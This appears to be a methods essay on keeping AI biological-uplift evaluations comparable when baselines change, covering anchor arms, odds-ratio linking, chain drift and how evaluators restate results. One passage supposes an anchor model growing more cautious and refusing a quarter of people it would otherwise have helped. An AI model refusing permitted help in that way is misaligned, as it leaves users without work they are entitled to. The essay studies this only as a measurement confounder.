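The specification below is for an invented study of a hypothetical model called Alder. The developer's policy requires stronger safeguards if Alder adds at least 15 percentage points to what novices could do with the tools of 2022. Participants in the new-model arm therefore use Alder with the 2022 tools, not today's.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether Alder needs stronger biological safeguards before its release in May 2027 |
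| Decision rule | Add the safeguards unless the whole 95% interval for Alder's uplift over the reference tools is below 15 points |
| Baseline date | 31 December 2022 |
| Task | Put a harmless fluorescent gene into laboratory bacteria, in four sessions of four hours |
| People | 300 adults with no laboratory training |
| Reference arm (100 people) | ClueWeb22 with a stored search engine, version 1.0; 150 laboratory videos from 2022 or earlier; no AI |
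| New-model arm (100 people) | The reference tools and Alder, version of 15 January 2027, with its safeguards off and no live web access |
| Ordinary-tools arm (100 people) | Live web search with AI answers; a stored copy of the best open-weight model available on 4 January 2027 |
| Before assignment | Tests of biology, searching and AI use; the same two-hour lesson on AI for everyone |
| Assignment | Random within three levels of AI experience |
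| Compliance | Managed laptops; activity logs; separate rooms; hourly pay with no bonus for success; an amnesty survey after the final payment |
| Grading | A machine reading of fluorescence, with a pass mark set in a pilot; staff do not know which arm a sample came from |
| Records kept for ten years | Readings, photographs, notebooks, searches, saved pages, chatbot conversations, grading rules and software |
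| Expected precision | About 8 points either way if Alder adds nothing and 10% succeed in both arms; about 13 points for Alder against ordinary tools |
| Known gaps | Participants have the knowledge and habits of 2027; the archive lacks many videos and some linked pages |
| Events that trigger a new baseline | The archived search engine stops working; the supplier changes the laboratory kit; fewer than 5% or more than 50% of a later reference arm succeed; novices can easily buy the finished product; the policy names a different year |
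| Latest review date | 1 March 2029 |
| Replacing the baseline | Run the old and new reference arms side by side at least once; an outside reviewer must approve the change |

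## How can results be linked when the baseline has to change?

Even a locked baseline eventually has to be replaced. METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026 and, in its progress report for February, already described the new suite as nearly saturated. Evaluators can compare results from a new baseline with earlier results only if they measure at least one thing against both baselines.

The overlap between two uplift studies can be an anchor arm, which repeats a condition from the earlier study so that researchers can put both studies on one scale. Drug trials, school exams and price statistics use versions of this method, and experience in those fields shows where it fails.

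### A worked example

Suppose that in year 1, researchers randomly assign 100 novices to use a set of reference tools and another 100 to use model A. By year 2 the archived search engine has stopped working, so nobody can run the reference arm again. To test model B, the researchers recruit 200 new novices and give half of them B and the other half A as an anchor.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
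| Reference tools | 10% succeed | Cannot be run |
| Model A | 30% | 36% |
| Model B | Not yet released | 48% |

It is tempting to compare 48% with 10% and report 38 points of uplift. But the success rate with A rose from 30% to 36%, although A itself didn't change. Perhaps people had become better at using chatbots, or the laboratory kit had become easier to use. Whatever raised A's result probably raised B's too. (It could also be chance. With arms of this size, a gap of 6 points or more would appear over a third of the time even if nothing had changed.)

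To link the studies, the researchers use only comparisons made within the same year:

A over reference tools, year 1: (30/70) / (10/90) = 3.86

B over A, year 2: (48/52) / (36/64) = 1.64

B over reference tools, linked: 3.86 × 1.64 = 6.33

These are odds ratios, so the last step is to convert the result to a success rate. The odds of success with the reference tools in year 1 were 10/90, or 0.111. Multiplying by 6.33 gives odds of 0.703, which is a success rate of 0.703 / 1.703, or about 41%. If model B had existed in year 1, about 41% of that year's novices would have succeeded with it. The other 7 points of the 48% come from a change in users or conditions, and the naive comparison wrongly includes them in model B's effect.

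Other scales give similar answers here. Adding the differences (20 points and 12 points) gives B a success rate of 42% on the year 1 base, and multiplying the ratios of success rates (3 and 1.33) gives 40%. The choice of scale matters more when success rates are high, because multiplying ratios can then give a rate above 100%.

The researchers also have to choose which year's conditions to use when reporting uplift. If the link holds, about 13% of year 2's novices would have succeeded with the reference tools, so B adds 35 points under year 2 conditions and 31 under year 1 conditions. If the researchers set a threshold at 33 points, they would need to specify which year's people it refers to.

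### How uncertainty grows with each link

For an odds ratio, the variance of the logarithm is approximately the sum of 1 divided by each count of successes and failures:

Year 1: 1/10 + 1/90 + 1/30 + 1/70 = 0.159

Year 2: 1/36 + 1/64 + 1/48 + 1/52 = 0.083

The two studies used different people, so their variances add up to 0.242, which has a square root of 0.492. Dividing and multiplying the linked ratio of 6.33 by e^(1.96 × 0.492), or 2.62, gives a 95% interval from about 2.4 to 16.6. If 10% is taken as the exact success rate with the reference tools, that interval corresponds to between 21% and 65% of novices succeeding with B.

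Each new link adds variance, so the interval widens. The table is calculated as if every later study were as precise as the one in year 2.

| Number of links | Divide and multiply the estimate by |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 4.0 |

With 400 people per arm instead of 100, the two-link interval would narrow to 3.9–10.3. A direct trial of B against the reference tools would be better still, because it would need only 200 people for a factor of about 2.1. Evaluators therefore shouldn't link results while they can still run the old baseline.

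### Old control groups in drug trials

A platform trial tests several drugs against a shared control group, and researchers can add or drop drugs while it runs. *Statistical modeling to adjust for time trends in adaptive platform trials* (2024) distinguishes two kinds of control patient. Concurrent controls joined while a given drug was in the trial, and non-concurrent controls joined before that drug was added. Using both kinds can reduce the number of patients a trial needs, but the earlier controls may have been sicker or had different care.

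Researchers can correct for this with the other arms. As Bofill Roig, König and colleagues (2022) explain in *Two approaches to analyze platform trials incorporating non-concurrent controls*, two recent methods both use data from all the treatment arms to estimate how outcomes changed over time, then adjust the old controls by that amount. A simple version divides the trial into periods and allows a jump between them:

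log odds of success = starting level + effect of the treatment + effect of the period

In the worked example, model A is the only arm in both years, so its results alone determine the period effect. Fitting this formula to the four success rates gives the same linked ratio of 6.33.

The formula assumes that time affects every arm equally. According to *On model-based time trend adjustments in platform trials with non-concurrent controls* (2021), the adjustment keeps false positives at the intended rate if this assumption holds, but estimates can be biased if trends differ between arms.

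In AI studies, a change between years may well affect people with AI differently from people with only the reference tools. Suppose A's rise from 30% to 36% came entirely from people learning to write better prompts. That skill wouldn't help the reference group, so its success rate in year 2 would still have been 10%. B's uplift in year 2 would then be the full 38 points, and the linked figure of 35 would be too low. The researchers couldn't detect this problem from A's results, because they would see the same 36% whether or not the reference group had also improved. A second anchor without AI could help, such as a group with only a printed manual. If that group's success rate stayed the same while A's rose, the researchers would have reason to think the change affected only people with AI.

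Some trials can skip the adjustment and pool old and new controls. *On model-based time trend adjustments* recommends this only in stable conditions, for example in a short trial with objective outcomes, similar patients and a standard treatment that has not changed recently. An uplift trial can be short and have objective outcomes, but everyday tools, its equivalent of standard treatment, change within months.

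*Treatment-control comparisons in platform trials including non-concurrent controls* (2024) also examines methods that give old controls less weight the more they differ from current ones. These methods need some current controls, so they can't help once a reference arm can no longer be run. European regulators have not settled when old controls are acceptable. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) is preparing a paper on controls taken from outside a trial, following a workshop in November 2025.

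### Shared questions in exams

Exam boards can't reuse the same test every year, because candidates would learn the answers. They write new versions and convert the scores to a common scale, a process called equating. Dorans, Moses and Eignor (2010) warn in *Principles and Practices of Test Score Equating* that a mistake in the conversion can affect every candidate's score.

One common design puts some of the same questions in both editions of a test. According to CASMA (2026), a centre for research on testing, the American AP exams, which school pupils take for college credit, do this.

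| | Questions found only in that edition | Shared questions |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 candidates, old edition | 60% | 50% |
| 2030 candidates, new edition | 60% | 55% |

The two groups scored the same on their own questions, but the 2030 group did 5 points better on the shared ones. The 2030 candidates therefore seem stronger, which means the new edition must be harder. If a point on the shared questions is worth a point on the rest, 60% on the new edition is equivalent to 65% on the old one.

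When a laboratory task has become too easy, an uplift researcher could keep several of its steps in the new task to link results from the two. The Epoch Capabilities Index relies on a similar overlap to compare AI models that were tested on different benchmarks.

The method depends on the shared questions staying equally hard for people of equal ability. If the answers had leaked, the 2030 candidates could have scored 55% without being any stronger. The new edition would then be no harder than the old one, and the conversion would give everyone 5 undeserved points. Leaked tasks can also end up in an AI model's training data. Anthropic considers its RNA test uncontaminated because the sequences are unpublished.

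The National Academies' *Uncommon Measures* (1999) adds two requirements for a widely used form of this method. All the questions must assess the same material, and a large, representative group must answer them. A hundred novices would be a small group by that standard. The first requirement rules out converting scores for writing a laboratory protocol into success rates for carrying it out, even if both tasks involve the same virus.

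NCME's *Educational Measurement Fifth Edition Chapter 11* (2026) includes simpler study designs, in which the same people take both editions of a test, or researchers randomly assign people from one pool to take either the old or the new one. These designs suit an evaluator whose old baseline still works, because they don't require estimating how two different groups compare.

### Price indices and chain drift

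Statisticians who measure inflation have to keep replacing the products they track as shops stop selling them. In chain-linking, they compare prices in each period with those in the one before, using products sold in both, and multiply the resulting price ratios together. This lets them compare prices decades apart even if few products were sold throughout.

Small errors can accumulate when results are chained, a problem statisticians call chain drift. Suppose coffee and bread both cost $2 and shoppers spend the same amount on each. In week 2 coffee is half price, and people buy so much that it makes up two thirds of their spending. In week 3 it costs $2 again. A simple chained index weights each price change by the share of spending at the start of the step.

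| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Week 1 to week 2 | 1/2 × 0.5 + 1/2 × 1 | 0.75 |
| Week 2 to week 3 | 2/3 × 2 + 1/3 × 1 | 1.67 |
| Week 1 to week 3, chained | 0.75 × 1.67 | 1.25 |

The index is up by 25%, although both prices are back where they started, because coffee had a weight of half in the index when its price fell and two thirds when its price rose.

Better formulas reduce chain drift. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics examined its own chained index in *"Chain drift" in the Chained Consumer Price Index* (2021) and found only small amounts of drift between 1999 and 2017. Its tests included checking the chained steps against direct comparisons and the results against multilateral indices, which use many periods at once. The latest international manual, the IMF's *Consumer Price Index Manual* (2025), covers both chain drift and multilateral indices, according to American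 Libraries' *Beyond Inflation Data*.

A chain of comparisons between AI models could drift because of novelty. Suppose people try harder with a brand-new model, which raises their odds of success by 10%, and the effect has worn off by the time that model becomes the anchor. Every link is then 10% too high. After five links, the estimate is 61% too high (1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61), while a direct comparison of the newest model with the original baseline would be only 10% too high. This drift is a measurement error, unlike biocreep in drug trials, where a real loss of effectiveness accumulates.

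Evaluators can check for drift by occasionally skipping a link. If B has 1.6 times the odds of A, and C has 1.5 times the odds of B, the chain puts C at 2.4 times the odds of A. If a direct trial of C against A gives 1.9, the chain's estimate may be about a quarter too high. With 100 people per arm, chance could easily explain that difference, so a useful check needs much larger groups.

### When a link is invalid

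A link fails if the company has retired or quietly changed the anchor model. Suppose model A has become more cautious by year 2 and refuses a quarter of the people it would otherwise have helped to succeed, which lowers its success rate from 36% to 27%. B still scores 48%. The odds ratio of B over A rises from 1.64 to 2.50, and the linked estimate for B on the year 1 base rises from 41% to 52%. The researchers would attribute A's decline to worse users or conditions, and so adjust B's result up from 48% when they should have adjusted it down.

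Leaked tasks can distort the link in a similar way. If B learned the solution to the laboratory task from its training data and A didn't, the link measures B's memory of that task as well as its ability to help with new ones.

Practice is harder to deal with. By year 2, many novices may have used A for months and know its quirks, while B came out last week. If practice explains all of A's rise from 30% to 36%, and none of it carries over to B, then 48% was also the right figure for B in year 1, and linking wrongly removed 7 points. Researchers can reduce this risk by training people equally on both models and checking whether the result differs between people who have used A before and people who haven't.

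If an evaluator can't rule out these problems, it is better to start a new series and mark the break clearly than to publish a linked figure that looks more reliable than it is.

### Rules for replacing a baseline

Five rules cover most of what an evaluator should do:

- Announce the change, the reason and the date before seeing any results on the new baseline.
- Run the old and new baselines together at least once, with the same models or with people randomly assigned from one pool.
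- Publish both series and show where they join.
- Restate old results on the new baseline where possible, and keep the original figures available.
- Never move a threshold silently. If it has to move, report the next result against both the old and the new one.

METR has come closest to following the second and third rules. For *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR ran 14 of its 33 models on the enlarged task suite and published the old and new estimates side by side. It left out the others because they were no longer available, needed major changes to their software tools, or were too far behind the best models to affect the trend. Two models were about to be withdrawn, so METR tested them on the new tasks early, using its old testing software.

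METR was replacing that software at the same time as the tasks, which could have made the effects of the two changes impossible to separate. It therefore ran five models on the old tasks with both the old and new software. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with the old software, but METR concluded that the switch explained only a small part of the overall change.

Joining the two series was harder because no single conversion factor would work. The new tasks lowered the estimates for both versions of GPT-4 and raised those for newer models such as GPT-5. METR used the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and the doubling time since 2019 came out at 196 days, the same as before. If the estimates for those three models would have fallen as much as GPT-4's on the new tasks, the combined series slightly understates how fast horizons have grown since 2019.

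METR also restates old results. After its statistical correction in March, it updated the published horizons and explained the mistake in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). Its results page still offers both series and a dated list of changes.

*Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, published by the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, lists nine versions of the company's Intelligence Index for 2026. Some revisions change the scale so much that old and new scores can't be compared directly. According to VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index*, the top models scored 73 on the version before January's update and 50 or below on the new one. Other revisions have little effect on scores. When Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced several AI graders in August, it restated its published scores and reported that most models had moved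 by less than a point and that the largest rise was 2.7.

The company also gives some warning of changes. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) said it had held back updates to keep the index stable during major launches, and that version 5 would contain more private test questions. Version 5 came out in October.

In June, the company set the scale for GDPval-AA, a test of office work, by giving human experts' performance 1,000 points. By October, it had switched to giving the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1,600 points. The version history records both decisions, but someone who remembers only that 1,000 points is human level could misread the newer scores.

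Anthropic's trials of virology protocols provide the best example involving people. Participants had two days in the Claude Opus 4 trial and four in the later Claude Opus 4.5 trial, so Anthropic compared each model with the control group from its own trial.

| | Opus 4 trial | Opus 4.5 trial |
|---|---|---|
| Time allowed | 2 days | 4 days |
| Average score with the model | 0.498 | 0.668 |
| Ratio to that trial's control group | 1.82 | 1.97 |

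The average score rose by 34%, but its ratio to the internet-only control group's score rose by only 8%. Using that group as an anchor assumes that the extra days helped people with and without the model in the same proportion.

Later comparisons were weaker. In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave the average score with Opus 4.5 as 0.61 instead of 0.668, without explaining the difference alongside the results. In April, the Opus 4.6 group in the Mythos Preview trial had the same average of 6.6 critical failures as in February, so Anthropic probably reused those results instead of testing Opus 4.6 on new people. If so, any change in the volunteers or graders since February would have counted as a difference between the models.

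Anthropic was more careful with its automated tests for Claude Mythos 5. It found errors that had slightly affected Claude Opus 4.8's scores and published revised figures with an explanation. When it added new measures to the RNA test, it kept applying its benchmarks to the original measures.

The last rule matters most for the virology trial. Before the Opus 4.5 results, Anthropic had registered that either fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of 18 or a score more than double the control group's would be an important signal of increasing capability. It warned that it might revise these criteria. In February it lowered the failure threshold to 1.8, saying that this better represented the obstacles people would face in a real laboratory. Its description of the trial no longer included the doubling criterion.

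Two months later, the group with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures. This met the original criterion of 4.5 but missed the new one of 1.8, and Anthropic compared the result only with the new one. The company may have been right that the original criterion was too easy to meet. But if it had reported both comparisons, readers would have known that the model met the criterion Anthropic set in 2025.
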